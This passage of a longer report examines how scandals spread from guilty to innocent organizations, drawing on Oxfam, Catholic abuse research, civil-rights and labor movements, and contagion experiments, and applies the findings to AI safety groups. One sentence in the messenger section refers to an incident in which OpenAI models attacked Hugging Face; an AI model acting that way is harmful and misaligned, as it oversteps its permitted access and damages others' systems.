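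Regular giving to Oxfam fell by 10% in the first year and by another 6% in the second, to £44.3 million according to Civil Society's *Oxfam sees income fall by £67m*. Oxfam blamed part of the later decline on a sector-wide problem, that young people find monthly giving less appealing. Clarke reports a larger loss of £14 million in the year after February 2018, as supporters left or gave less. That figure may include the £8.4 million drop in income from events and appeals, which Oxfam attributed to fewer major emergencies that year.

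Oxfam lost far more income from institutions than from individual donors. Institutional payments fell by 11% in the first year and by a further £17.4 million in the second, a drop of £41 million over two years, compared with £8 million for regular giving. Oxfam had stopped bidding for British government money, which had been worth about £22 million a year, while the regulator investigated. Brexit also made it harder to bid for European Union funds, and the 30% drop in the value of new contracts followed a record year.

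Oxfam's losses of institutional funding took longer to appear because money was still coming in from existing contracts. It entered 2019/20 with more than £81 million from institutions already secured for that year. It had also predicted the fall and cut costs early, which was important because its general reserves of £25 million covered only about two months of unrestricted spending. Its workforce shrank by 220, to 5,054, mainly because it reorganized to cut operating costs. It cut about 112 full-time-equivalent posts but moved some of the staff to other jobs, so only 66 people left through redundancy.

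Some of the cost fell on organizations that had done nothing wrong. Oxfam's grants to local partners dropped from £89.4 million to £77.5 million. It supported almost as many partners as before (486, down from 490) but made 18% fewer grants. Part of this reduction would have happened anyway because there were fewer emergencies to respond to.

### Charities built around one person

Oxfam could replace its chief executive without losing its identity, which is harder for a charity named after a person or known mainly through one.

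The cyclist Lance Armstrong founded the cancer charity that became known as Livestrong, whose yellow wristbands were made by the sportswear company Nike. In October 2012, after the US Anti-Doping Agency published its evidence that Armstrong had used banned drugs, he stepped down as the charity's chair and soon left its board. Nike dropped him as a sponsored athlete but said it would keep supporting the charity. Seven months later, Nike announced that it would stop making Livestrong products. The charity had taken no part in the doping and had separated from its founder within weeks, but it still lost its best-known commercial partner. Livestrong survived, with its own staff and programs.

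The Captain Tom Foundation took its name from Tom Moore, an army veteran who became a national hero in Britain in 2020 by walking laps of his garden to raise money for health service charities. Moore died in 2021 with an excellent reputation, and the scandal concerned his family. Roberts, writing for the research consultancy nfpSynergy, recounts that Moore's daughter received £800,000 from sales of his books, which some readers thought would go to charity, and had to demolish a spa built at her home without the right permission. The foundation stopped taking donations in 2023. Its income depended on Moore's name, which others could still damage after his death.

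### Effects on other charities

The Oxfam GB scandal drove donors away from Oxfam Hong Kong because the two share a name, although they are separate members of Oxfam International, a confederation of 19 organizations. South China Morning Post's *Oxfam Hong Kong loses 715 donors worth over HK$1.1 million a year* reported that these losses occurred in the first 11 days.

The evidence that a scandal hurts charities with a different name is weaker. Save the Children and several other aid groups came under scrutiny in 2018, but partly over allegations against them. Clarke points out that the Sport Relief telethon that March raised £38 million on the night, down from £55 million two years earlier, and that estimated giving to all British charities fell from £10.3 billion to £10.1 billion. Clarke suggests that the scandal, along with general fatigue, may have cost the sector £200 million. The 2%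 fall in total giving is too small to attribute to any one cause, and telethon audiences vary from year to year.

Polls show a loss of trust more clearly than donation figures show a loss of money. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reports that after the aid scandals, the share of Britons who considered charities trustworthy fell below half for the first time. TheJournal.ie's *The Rehab/CRC effect?* describes a survey of 1,000 people in Ireland after controversies at two charities, the Central Remedial Clinic and Rehab. Nine in ten regular donors said they trusted charities in general less as a result, but 47% of them strongly agreed that they would still give, while looking a little more closely at where the money went.

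Some charities have even received more donations after hostile coverage, according to Civil Society's *What does inverse giving mean for the charity sector?* (2023). This is most likely when supporters see the attack as unjust. Donations to Britain's lifeboat charity jumped in 2021 after the politician Nigel Farage criticized it for rescuing migrants at sea. The lifeboat charity's critics objected to it doing its job, whereas Oxfam's had evidence of misconduct. The 2026 attacks on effective altruism resemble the lifeboat case in that respect, although far fewer people know and admire the movement.

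### The Catholic abuse scandals

The best evidence on how scandals affect giving comes from the Catholic Church in the United States. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, compiled 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010 from a public list of accused clergy kept by the nonprofit Bishop Accountability. They dated each scandal by the first newspaper article about the accusation. Their analysis does not depend on whether each accusation was true, because they measured the effect of publicity.

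The two economists could count several scandals for one priest, each in a different place. If a priest allegedly abused children in town A in 1975 and was working in town C when a newspaper reported it in 2003, they counted one scandal in each town. They had 1,125 scandals in places where the accused was working when the allegations were reported and 1,899 in places where the abuse had allegedly happened.

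The timing of these scandals is close to a natural experiment. Decades often passed between the abuse and the news, and a Boston Globe investigation in January 2002 set off a wave of accusations across the country, so the date had little to do with how a particular parish was doing. Bottan and Perez-Truglia compared each zip code with others over time, using an equation of this form:

outcome = a × (scandals in the past three years) + b × (scandals four or more years ago) + c × (scandals in the coming two years) + controls

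The controls remove fixed differences between places and changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient c is a check on the method and should be zero, because a scandal can't affect a parish before anybody knows about it. It was close to zero for schools, religious staff and donations. The table shows b, the lasting effect of one scandal on the zip code where it happened.

| Outcome | Effect after four or more years |
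|---|---|
| Catholic schools | −5.3% |
| Staff of churches of all faiths | −3.0% |
| Tax-deductible gifts to all charities | −1.3% |
| Gifts to Catholic social service charities | −12.9% |
| Staff of social service organizations | −3.6% |

The estimate for gifts to Catholic charities is the least certain of these because the data covered only 437 zip codes, but it is consistent with the others. Catholic households gave about 23% of donations in the affected areas, so a 1.3% fall in all giving implies a fall of about 5.7% in theirs. About half of their gifts may go to Catholic charities. If those charities bore the whole loss, they would have lost about 11% of their gifts from these households.

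Total giving fell by only 0.3% in the first three years after a scandal, too little to distinguish from zero. It then dropped and had not recovered more than ten years later. A charity that checked its income a year after a scandal could easily conclude that the worst was over, as Oxfam's fundraisers did within weeks.

In surveys of people raised as Catholics, most of those who left the Church in the first three years after a scandal joined another denomination and kept attending services. Later, most of them had no religion, and the share who went to church more than once a month was 12 percentage points lower than it would have been without the scandal. Belief in God was 0.6 points higher and belief in an afterlife 1.2 points higher, both well within the margin of error. Bottan and Perez-Truglia could rule out a fall in belief as large as the fall in attendance, but not a smaller one. They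 also found no significant change in voting, the return of census forms or trust in other people.

The paper's preferred explanation is that congregations ask people for money, tell them about good causes and expect them to give. People who leave no longer get those requests, so they give less without having become less generous. Total giving did not fall at once, which counts against the alternative explanation that people came to dislike anything with a Catholic label.

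Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimated that the scandals reduced charitable giving by about $2.4 billion a year. Lawsuits and other direct costs had come to roughly $3 billion over forty years. The yearly figure is a high-end estimate because it uses the effect after nine or more years, about twice the average lasting effect. It also assumes that people who didn't itemize deductions reacted like those who did. Even at half the estimated size, the lost donations would have exceeded these direct costs within three years.

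### Who lost and who gained

Giving fell by an estimated 1.7% in parishes where the accused priest was working at the time of the accusation and by 1.1% in parishes where the abuse had allegedly taken place, a difference that could easily be chance. Some parishes in the first group had simply taken on a priest with a hidden past. Because the two groups had similar losses, lawsuits can't explain the whole decline, since only parishes where abuse had allegedly happened could face them.

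The effects were much smaller in neighboring zip codes, less than half as large for schools and religious staff, and nearly disappeared one zip code further out. Because the method compares affected places with unaffected ones, it can't detect any loss of trust that spread across the whole country after 2002.

In *Substitution and Stigma*, University of Notre Dame economist Hungerman estimated that the Catholic abuse scandals moved more than $3 billion in donations to non-Catholic faiths. The people who left often chose churches very unlike their old one. Baptist churches gained significantly, while the Episcopal Church, whose services are much closer to Catholic ones, did not. Donors would behave this way if they distrusted organizations that resemble the guilty one. The innocent organization most like it would then miss out on the donors who leave, even if it kept its own.

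The effect of a scandal also seems to depend on how committed members are. *Losing the faith*, a study of individual churches in the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, found that a church's link to an accused priest reduced the kinds of participation typical of occasional Catholics. But regular attendance also fell in the national survey data, which suggests that scandals affect committed members too.

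### Volunteers and attempts at repair

People seem slower to withdraw their time than their money after a scandal. Jedicke, Nolte and Lindenmeier surveyed 415 German volunteers between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Volunteer Responses to Scandals in Nonprofit Organizations*. Participants read invented accounts of board members mismanaging money and said whether they would continue to support the organization. A March 2026 research note on the study reports that willingness to donate and willingness to volunteer both fell, but willingness to donate fell more. The more serious people thought the misconduct was, the less willing they were to donate, while seriousness had no significant direct effect on volunteering.

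The proposed explanation is that volunteering is tied to friendships and identity, while a donor can cancel a payment without anyone noticing. This fits the Catholic evidence that giving depends on social ties. But respondents were predicting what they would do in an imaginary case, and real volunteers might leave once their friends did. Volunteers who saw a scandal as serious and could not resolve their discomfort tended to judge the whole organization as bad and were more likely to stop volunteering.

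The research note advises charities to apologize, point to their programs' successes, and give volunteers context that makes the criticized behavior easier to justify. Giving that context is risky when the criticism is correct. For example, Oxfam's critics in 2018 were angry partly because they thought the charity had played down its staff's behavior in 2011.

Punishing people after a scandal may not bring donors back. Chronicle of Philanthropy (2019) describes an experiment in which participants imagined that they had given $250 to a nonprofit whose chief financial officer was later caught stealing. In different versions, the nonprofit prosecuted the thief, fired a chief executive who had known nothing about the theft, apologized, or reorganized its board. Neither the prosecution nor the firing persuaded people to keep giving as much as before, and the firing seemed to make matters worse.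 A board that fires an innocent leader to reassure donors may therefore still lose donations.

### Small donors and grantmakers in AI safety

Few AI safety organizations depend on monthly gifts from thousands of people. The closest are effective altruism organizations that collect donations from individuals, such as EA Funds and Giving What We Can. Both attracted fewer people in the year after FTX collapsed, and Oxfam's record suggests that such a decline can last longer.

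The Catholic findings suggest that AI safety groups could lose donations even if their supporters keep their beliefs. Most effective altruists kept their principles after FTX, as most Catholics kept their faith after the church's scandals. But if people give partly because a community asks them to, a member who stops going to meetings may stop giving to AI safety without changing their mind about the risk. University groups and local chapters resemble parishes in this respect, and a scandal involving one organizer would probably hurt that organizer's chapter most.

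Research nonprofits that depend on grants have income like Oxfam's institutional income, but from far fewer funders. Suppose Lantern, the imaginary testing group with a $3 million budget, had thousands of small donors and lost 10% of its income after a scandal. It would be $300,000 short and might leave a post or two unfilled. But Lantern gets $2.4 million from one foundation. If there is a one-in-eight chance that the foundation leaves after a scandal, the average loss is also $300,000, but Lantern will either lose nothing or lose 80% of its income and probably close.

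Professional grantmakers are better placed than the public to read an investigator's report, ask to see the accounts and tell a guilty organization from others in its field. They also usually pay grants they have already promised, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX, so a grantee would often have until the next renewal to make its case. Oxfam's institutional contracts gave it a similar delay.

But grantmakers also have reputations to protect, and may not wait for the facts. The British aid minister publicly demanded that Oxfam's chief executive resign two days after the Times story, when, as Clarke points out, nobody had yet tested the allegations. AI safety funders have been similarly cautious. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant after three days, and Good Ventures decided to stop supporting Lightcone. An organization with only one such funder could lose its funding because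 the funder fears embarrassment, as well as through its own mistakes.

Many AI safety groups are both young and small, so the average closure rate after fraud also understates their risk. In a group of twelve, the founder is likely to be the executive whose fraud would do the most damage. The fraud study covers organizations whose own staff or leaders had done something wrong, so it gives no closure rate for groups that merely share a funder or a label with the guilty one. Oxfam Hong Kong, the closest example here of such a group, lost several hundred donors but stayed open.

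## Comparative histories of social movements that lost or disowned a leader

When a charity or church loses its leader, it usually has a formal position to fill. A social movement may have only a person whom people follow out of conviction, and its income, volunteers and plans can all depend on that conviction.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known account of charismatic leadership. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), published after his death, distinguishes three grounds on which people accept authority. Legal authority rests on rules, traditional authority on long custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to the exceptional qualities of one individual. His definition of charisma depends only on how followers see the leader, so it applies to swindlers as well as heroes.

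In its pure form, charismatic authority has no salaries, fixed duties or written rules. The leader calls disciples personally, and they live on gifts. A leader who keeps failing is likely to lose the followers.

A group built around a charismatic leader has to change to last, a process Weber called the routinization of charisma. *Economy and Society* (1978 translation) describes how the group needs a regular income and how paid staff become distinct from ordinary members. Authority then tends to pass to heirs or to offices. In a bureaucracy, Weber's name for an organization run by officials under rules, the organization's money is separate from the officials' own, written files store what people know, and someone new fills each vacancy. These features reduce key-person dependence. Weber expected conflict during the change because followers don't easily forget their personal ties to the leader.

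Weber also warned that real organizations mix the types. Lantern, the imaginary testing group, spends money like a bureaucracy, with a payroll and job titles, but raises it more like a charismatic group, since most of its income depends on one foundation director's trust in its founder, Ruth.

### Formal and informal groups in the abortion-rights movement

The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg studied the effects of formal structure in a 1988 article on the American abortion-rights movement. Formal groups had set procedures and a clear division of labor. Informal ones made decisions as they went, so individual leaders had more influence and a new leader could change the whole group.

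Formal structure helped groups last. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, citing Staggenborg, recounts that the national group NARAL became more professional and formal after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to abortion. The change helped NARAL maintain itself, lobby and go to court. Supporters were harder to mobilize after the victory, but attacks by the other side helped rebuild the movement.

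*Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) summarizes research that links professional organizations to movement survival but also to less innovation in tactics and strategy. It associates innovation with individual activists, who were more typical of the antiabortion side. These links don't prove that professional structure helped movements survive or made them less innovative. A steady income lets a group afford managers and procedures, and the income itself may be what keeps the group alive.

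Most AI safety nonprofits already have boards, budgets and paid staff, so their choice is how much more formal structure to add. The hiring freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute illustrates that such structure protects the people who control it.

### Three movements compared

Three American movements lost or disowned a prominent leader in different ways.

| | Southern Christian Leadership Conference | United Farm Workers | Black Lives Matter |
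|---|---|---|---|
| Main shock | Martin Luther King's death, 1968 | Cesar Chavez's death, 1993; abuse allegations, 2026 | Dispute over a foundation's finances, from 2020 |
| Who held the money | The organization, through its own donor list | The union, under Chavez's close control | One national foundation |
| Who held the members | Local affiliates | The union, through contracts with growers | Local groups, though most protesters belonged to none |
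| Who set the strategy | King, with strong-willed lieutenants | Chavez | Nobody for the movement as a whole |

### The Southern Christian Leadership Conference

Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers founded the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) in 1957 to coordinate local civil rights protests. According to the King Institute's *Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC)*, it was an umbrella for affiliated groups and did not seek individual members. After an assassin killed King in April 1968, the affiliates still had their own members and churches, but the national body had to keep its donors and staff without him.

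A few years after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated in 1968, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) had much less income and far fewer field workers than at its peak. Atlanta magazine's *S.C.L.C* (1972) reported that income reached $2 million in peak years, including 1965 and 1968, but was $900,000 in 1971, a fall of 55%, or about 60% after inflation. The SCLC had once had a hundred or more workers in the field. By the time of the article it had a dozen, plus 48 other staff, mostly in offices.

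These figures exaggerate the effect of King's death. Donors were unusually generous in the peak years, which were those of the great marches and the assassination. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the 1965 income at only $1.5 million, which would make the fall 40%. The organization was also in trouble before 1968. After it shifted its focus to urban poverty in Chicago in 1965, it had two years of failure and declining morale, according to BlackPast's *Southern Christian Leadership Conference*. *The Organization Behind the Man* (Chalmers, 1987), a review of Adam Fairclough's history of the SCLC, lists other pressures at the time, including a white backlash, urban riots and the Vietnam War. Donors had also given money to fight legal segregation, and that fight was largely won by 1965.

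The loss most clearly due to King's death was cohesion. King's lieutenants had large egos, and EBSCO credits his public profile and forceful mediation with keeping them working together. A staff member told Atlanta magazine that King used to describe them as "a team of wild horses." Most had left within four years. Jesse Jackson resigned after the SCLC's board tried to limit the near-autonomy of the Chicago operation, and he promptly founded a rival group, which kept his talents in the movement but outside the SCLC.

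This happened despite an orderly succession. King had chosen his close friend Ralph Abernathy as his successor, and the organization accepted the choice. *Charisma and Charismatic Tendencies in Martin Luther King, Jr.'s Leadership Style* (Thomas and Thomas, 2004) argues that this transferred King's authority to the office, so that later presidents could draw on it without being charismatic themselves. Some evidence supports this. Abernathy led a successful campaign for hospital workers in Charleston in 1969, and in a poll a few years after King's death, Black Americans ranked him as their most respected leader.

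Abernathy inherited King's office but not his ability to raise money or his hold over the staff. The SCLC owned a list of about 200,000 donors, one of the best of its kind, but could not make them give as they had to King. *Looking Back and Moving Forward*, an account of the SCLC's archive at Emory University, quotes Abernathy's complaint that people credited King with the gains of the 1968 Poor People's Campaign and blamed Abernathy for its failures. Other successors to famous founders may recognize this problem.

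Abernathy resigned in 1977. The Emory account attributes his resignation to money problems and internal tensions, while the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Southern Christian Leadership Conference* says he left to run for Congress. The two explanations are compatible. Joseph Lowery, the next president, served for twenty years. The SCLC had become smaller and less visible, but in 1985 he led a boycott that made a supermarket chain stop selling South African goods.

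The SCLC's later history suggests that routinization was never complete. Between 1997 and 2012, King's son and later a nephew held the presidency, with others serving in between. The board also elected King's daughter Bernice, who declined in January 2011 after failing to agree on terms. Four decades after the assassination, the organization was still looking for authority in King's family, an example of what Weber called hereditary charisma. By then a former national chairman faced theft charges. The Coastal Courier's *MLK daughter's exit leaves SCLC in doubt* quoted Andrew Young, one of King's closest advisers, as saying "We should've closed it down years ago," but the organization continued to operate.

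### The United Farm Workers

Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta cofounded the union that became the United Farm Workers (UFW), and Chavez led it until his death in 1993. Unlike the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the UFW had members who worked under union contracts, so they could gain higher pay whatever they thought of the union's president.

Inside the union, however, authority was close to Weber's pure type. Many of the staff were volunteers who worked for room, board and a few dollars a week. In 1978 the union's board narrowly sided with Chavez against paying its lawyers salaries, and most of them left. Chavez also pushed out organizers he suspected of disloyalty. The union shrank in the 1980s, but growers and hostile state officials share the blame, so the decline can't be used to measure the harm Chavez's methods did. The departures do show that a movement can lose much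 of its staff and knowledge while its leader is still in place, which a study of deaths or resignations would miss. Arturo Rodriguez, Chavez's son-in-law, took over in 1993 and stayed for 25 years.

Allegations against Chavez became public in March 2026, when the New York Times reported that two women, both daughters of movement organizers, said he had sexually abused them as girls in the 1970s. Huerta said he had abused her in the 1960s (summarized in Michigan Public's *Cesar Chavez abused and raped women and girls, NYT investigation says*, 2026). She said she had stayed silent for 60 years because speaking out would hurt the farmworker movement (Figueroa, *César Chávez, noted for his Catholicism*, 2026).

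Key-person dependence can do harm long before the leader leaves. If people believe a cause can't survive its leader's disgrace, those the leader mistreats have a reason to stay silent, and the organization loses its chance to act while the leader can still be removed. AI safety groups built around one founder or donor could create the same pressure, even if nobody intends it.

The Washington Times (2026) reported on March 17, the day before the investigation appeared, that the UFW had withdrawn from its annual celebration of Chavez's birthday. Chavez had been dead for almost 33 years, so the union no longer depended on its founder for money, knowledge or access, only for legitimacy. The timing was still bad because the union was already in a legal dispute with the Trump administration, as James and Mejia reported in the Los Angeles Times.

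The effects spread beyond the union. The same day, the legal aid organization CRLA published its *Statement on Cesar Chavez Abuse Allegations* (2026). CRLA had begun separately in 1966, as part of a federal program against poverty, but its founders were inspired by the farmworkers. The Cesar Chavez Foundation, whose name made its problem harder, pledged support for victims and said it would work out its future identity (SNAP's *Advocates work to reconcile César Chavez’s labor rights legacy* (2026)). CalMatters' *They once taught about a hero* (2026) describes how college teachers were revising their courses by the summer. It is too early to tell whether any of these organizations has lost members or income. The union has the best prospects, because its members have a practical reason to stay.

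### Black Lives Matter

Black Lives Matter began as a slogan in 2013, and its three creators built a network around it. Millions of people marched in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd, most of them without joining an organization. The Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation, one of the movement's organizations, took in about $90 million that year.

In November 2020, ten local Black Lives Matter chapters complained publicly that the movement's foundation had given them little money and little say. Patrisse Cullors, a cofounder of the movement who was running the foundation, left in May 2021 after press reports about her property purchases. She denied misusing donations. In April 2022, New York magazine reported that the foundation had bought a house in Southern California for nearly $6 million.

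Most of the movement's loss of support came before these events, according to polls by the Pew Research Center. In June 2020, 67% of American adults supported Black Lives Matter. By September, before the chapters had complained, support had fallen 12 points to 55%. It was 56% in March 2022, after Cullors had left, and 51% in the spring of 2023, a year after the report about the house. This later drop could have other causes, such as fading memories of 2020.

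The controversy may still have hurt local chapters badly, since a national poll on a movement doesn't measure donations to a local group. The chapters shared the foundation's name but had no control over its money, so they were exposed to its reputation and could do little to protect it. Small AI safety groups that use the effective altruism label are in a similar position with the movement's large donors.

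### Freeman on groups without leaders

The feminist writer Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) that a movement cannot avoid these problems by having no leaders. She was responding to the women's liberation movement, which favored leaderless groups as a reaction against an over-structured society.

Freeman wrote, in a passage that the P2P Foundation's *Tyranny of Structurelessness* reproduces, that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure. If the group refuses to write its rules down, only insiders know them. Friends who also talk outside meetings come to decide things together, often without meaning to. The group cannot dismiss them because it never appointed them. Psych Safety's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* adds that such an elite is harder to challenge than official leaders because it can deny that it exists.

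Freeman also wrote that when a movement has not chosen a spokesperson, the press picks one, often someone with a talent for publicity. Other members resent the "star" but have no way to replace them.

Freeman argued from experience and offered no data. Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), called the essay destructive and accused it of distorting the movement. Levine saw small, leaderless groups as a strength. An opponent can't disable such groups by removing a leader, and they avoid the kind of succession fight that divided the SCLC.

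Freeman's account fits effective altruism and the online communities around AI safety quite well. Sam Bankman-Fried was a "star" in Freeman's sense. He held no office in the movement, so no board could have removed him as its public face. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Nick Bostrom's old email but had no position to take away from him. The UFW, by contrast, could issue one statement on the union's behalf and cancel its part in a celebration.

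In 2026, the movement's representatives told critics that nobody was in charge, which sounds like the denial that makes informal elites hard to challenge. Freeman would probably have told the members who saw a leadership vacuum after FTX that people were already leading the movement, but that the members could not see who they were.

Freeman's remedies include democratically assigning tasks to named people, rotating those tasks, holding the people accountable to the group and sharing information widely. Adopting only one may achieve little, as with OpenAI's safety committee, which had rotating leaders but no public list of members.

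Freeman argued that loose structure suited women's groups that met to talk about their lives, but failed when the same groups tried to carry out projects. By that standard, an AI safety reading group or web forum can stay informal. But a circle of friends whose private advice decides who gets a grant is acting as a committee, and applicants need to know who its members are.

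## Experiments on guilt by association

Histories of movements and charities rarely show how much of a loss came from a scandal and how much from other things happening at the time. In an experiment, researchers can separate the two because they decide who hears the bad news.

The usual method is a vignette experiment. Participants read a short description of an organization or event, and a computer randomly picks which version each person sees. The versions differ in only one detail, such as whether the organization is a charity or a company. Random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious readers about evenly across the groups, so if the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference.

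### Charities and companies accused of the same thing

*The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) reports three vignette experiments that tested two opposite predictions about how people react when a charity misbehaves. One was that they give it the benefit of the doubt because of its good works. The other was that they expect more of a charity and turn against it more sharply, which the team called moral disillusionment.

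The 1,372 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read about GlobalDress, an online clothing shop that the researchers had invented but presented as real. Some read that it was an ordinary business and others that it was a charity. They rated their trust in the shop from 1 to 7 before and after reading about some misconduct. In the first experiment (330 people), the chief executive had stolen $50,000. In the second (539 people), the chief executive and other directors had paid for sex in developing countries. In the third (503 people), the shop bought clothes from a Bangladeshi factory that abused its workers and employed twelve-year-olds.

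Trust collapsed in every version, and it fell further for the charity. The table shows the averages from the third experiment.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 6.01 | 2.64 | −3.37 |
| Company | 5.06 | 2.36 | −2.70 |

The charity lost 0.67 points more than the company, but it started almost a point ahead and was still slightly ahead at the end. Across the three experiments, the charities lost most or all of their initial lead, but none ended up clearly less trusted than the company.

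The size of the penalty also depends on how one measures it. The lowest possible score is 1, so the charity in the third experiment could lose at most 5.01 points and the company 4.06. Each lost about two thirds of the points it could lose. On this measure people punished the two about equally, and the charity lost more points because it started higher.

Hornsey and colleagues have separate evidence for disillusionment. Participants rated how far the misconduct clashed with their image of the organization, averaging 5.78 out of 7 for the charity and 4.31 for the company. The statistical analysis is consistent with the clash lowering trust and lower trust making people less willing to recommend the shop. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of organization, so the evidence for both of these links is correlational.

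In the second experiment, trust fell most when the charity's stated mission was to help women, less when its mission was environmental, and least for the company. By analogy, a group that exists to test AI models honestly would probably lose more trust by faking a test than by falsifying its expenses. In the third experiment, trust fell a long way even among participants who read that only a site manager had known about the factory, though it fell further among those who read that the whole board had known.

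*Expectancy Violations After Moral Transgressions*, a later pair of studies, reports that nonprofits did not attract significantly more vindictive online comments than companies after misconduct. People may lose more trust in a charity without being more inclined to punish it.

These experiments measure the first reaction of people with no stake in the organization. Participants earned about a dollar and learned that GlobalDress existed only minutes before learning of its disgrace, so none had given to it for ten years or had friends who worked there. Average trust in the first experiment dropped by three points on a seven-point scale, while Oxfam's regular giving fell by 10% in the year after its real scandal. Trust and donations are different measures, but the contrast suggests that vignettes exaggerate the immediate damage. A single online session also can't detect slow damage. Donations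 in American Catholic parishes barely moved for three years after an abuse scandal and then fell. The people who matter most to AI safety groups, such as foundation staff and legislators' aides, make up a tiny part of any such sample.

### When a scandal spreads

GlobalDress was guilty in every version of the scenario, so Hornsey's results concern scandal and don't measure contagion. Testing contagion requires participants to judge an organization that did nothing wrong.

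*When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on how one brand's scandal affects others. A scandal was more likely to damage a whole product category when the disgraced brand was typical of it, and more likely to damage a particular competitor when the two brands were similar. If the scandal had not spread to a competitor, a denial from that competitor made people think worse of it.

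Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment with real restaurant names and invented outbreaks of food poisoning. An outbreak at a strong brand such as McDonald's made people hesitate to visit its direct competitor, Wendy's, but had little effect on the weaker chains Carl's Jr. and Hardee's. An outbreak at a weak brand spread further, hurting both weak and strong competitors and even Outback Steakhouse, which isn't a fast-food restaurant. This seems to conflict with the idea that typical brands do the most harm to competitors, since few brands are more typical of fast food than McDonald's. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a scandal at a little-known AI safety group could hurt the famous ones.

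In real markets, people act on such associations with their own money. Henrich Greve, who studied one such case with Stefan Jonsson and Takako Fujiwara-Greve, describes it in INSEAD Knowledge's *Skandia Scandal*. The Swedish insurer Skandia was involved in three scandals in the early 2000s, including one in which close relatives of its top managers had been renting apartments at very low prices. Customers withdrew money from the funds of Skandia's mutual fund company, which had done nothing wrong, and from funds run by companies that belonged to other, innocent insurers. The only thing these companies had in common with Skandia's was that an insurer owned them. AI safety nonprofits that share a type of funder are in roughly the same position.

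Car recalls show a similar pattern. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017), a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model cost a carmaker about $3.8 million in monthly sales revenue. The damage was greatest when the brands came from the same country or shared a name, or when the brand in trouble dominated the market. An analysis of 121 scandals involving celebrity endorsers also found that the share prices of the endorsed companies' competitors fell on average, and fell more in industries where firms were alike.

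Similarity to an organization in crisis can sometimes help. *On the Tip of the Brain* examines the 2015 E. coli outbreak at Chipotle's Seattle restaurants. Other Mexican restaurants close to a Chipotle gained in reputation, while restaurants of other kinds did not. The gain lasted only as long as the outbreak was on people's minds. The proposed explanation is that customers blamed practices that set Chipotle apart from the rest of the industry, which made its nearest substitutes look better.

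Resembling the guilty firm can therefore help or harm a rival, depending on what people think caused the failure. The firm's closest rivals may gain business if customers blame something peculiar to that firm, but customers will suspect them next if they blame a practice common to the whole industry.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

For advocates, contagion matters most if a bad reputation makes people disbelieve a true warning. An experiment could test this by having participants read the same warning about AI, attributed at random to a respected scientist, to a scientist with ties to a discredited donor, or to nobody. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several come close.

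The most relevant experiment is *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026). In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo describing a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated its credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science. The data are public, but their description includes no results. With about 106 readers per source, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also compared types of source rather than particular people or organizations, and none of the sources had been discredited.

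Another experiment tested how people react to claims about AI's environmental effects. The content of the message changed their views on regulation, but whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Both are ordinary sources, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a notorious one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner (who once worked for FTX's Future Fund), or a magazine article that did not discuss catastrophe. Because each author came with a different text, differences in reactions could come from the author or the text. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people but varied the theme, not the speaker. Risks to jobs and children moved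 people most, and human extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

The best evidence about named messengers comes from focus groups, which are not randomized. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced their warnings with an account of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July. It was much more persuasive and horrified many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

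Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, and different people may react differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping the three names or show which of them put conservatives off. Conservatives in the sessions were already unmoved by these messengers before officials began their September campaign against effective altruism. In the first round, participants supported six specific safety policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, which suggests that a distrusted advocate may reduce support for particular rules less than support for the field's larger claims.

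Polls about trust point the same way but record only what people say. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five trusted nobody. Others trusted sources including AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. People who knew little about current AI were more likely to rely on AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. People may therefore be less receptive to a warning from an AI researcher even before anyone has attacked the researcher.

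### A worked prediction

Suppose an investigation finds that Ruth, the founder of the imaginary testing group Lantern, faked an AI model's test results. Lantern describes itself as part of effective altruism and gets most of its money from one foundation. The table ranks four innocent organizations by how much harm they should expect from the scandal.

| Organization | Link to Lantern | Expected damage | When to speak |
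|---|---|---|---|
| Rival testing group | Same work and foundation; two former Lantern engineers | Heavy | At once |
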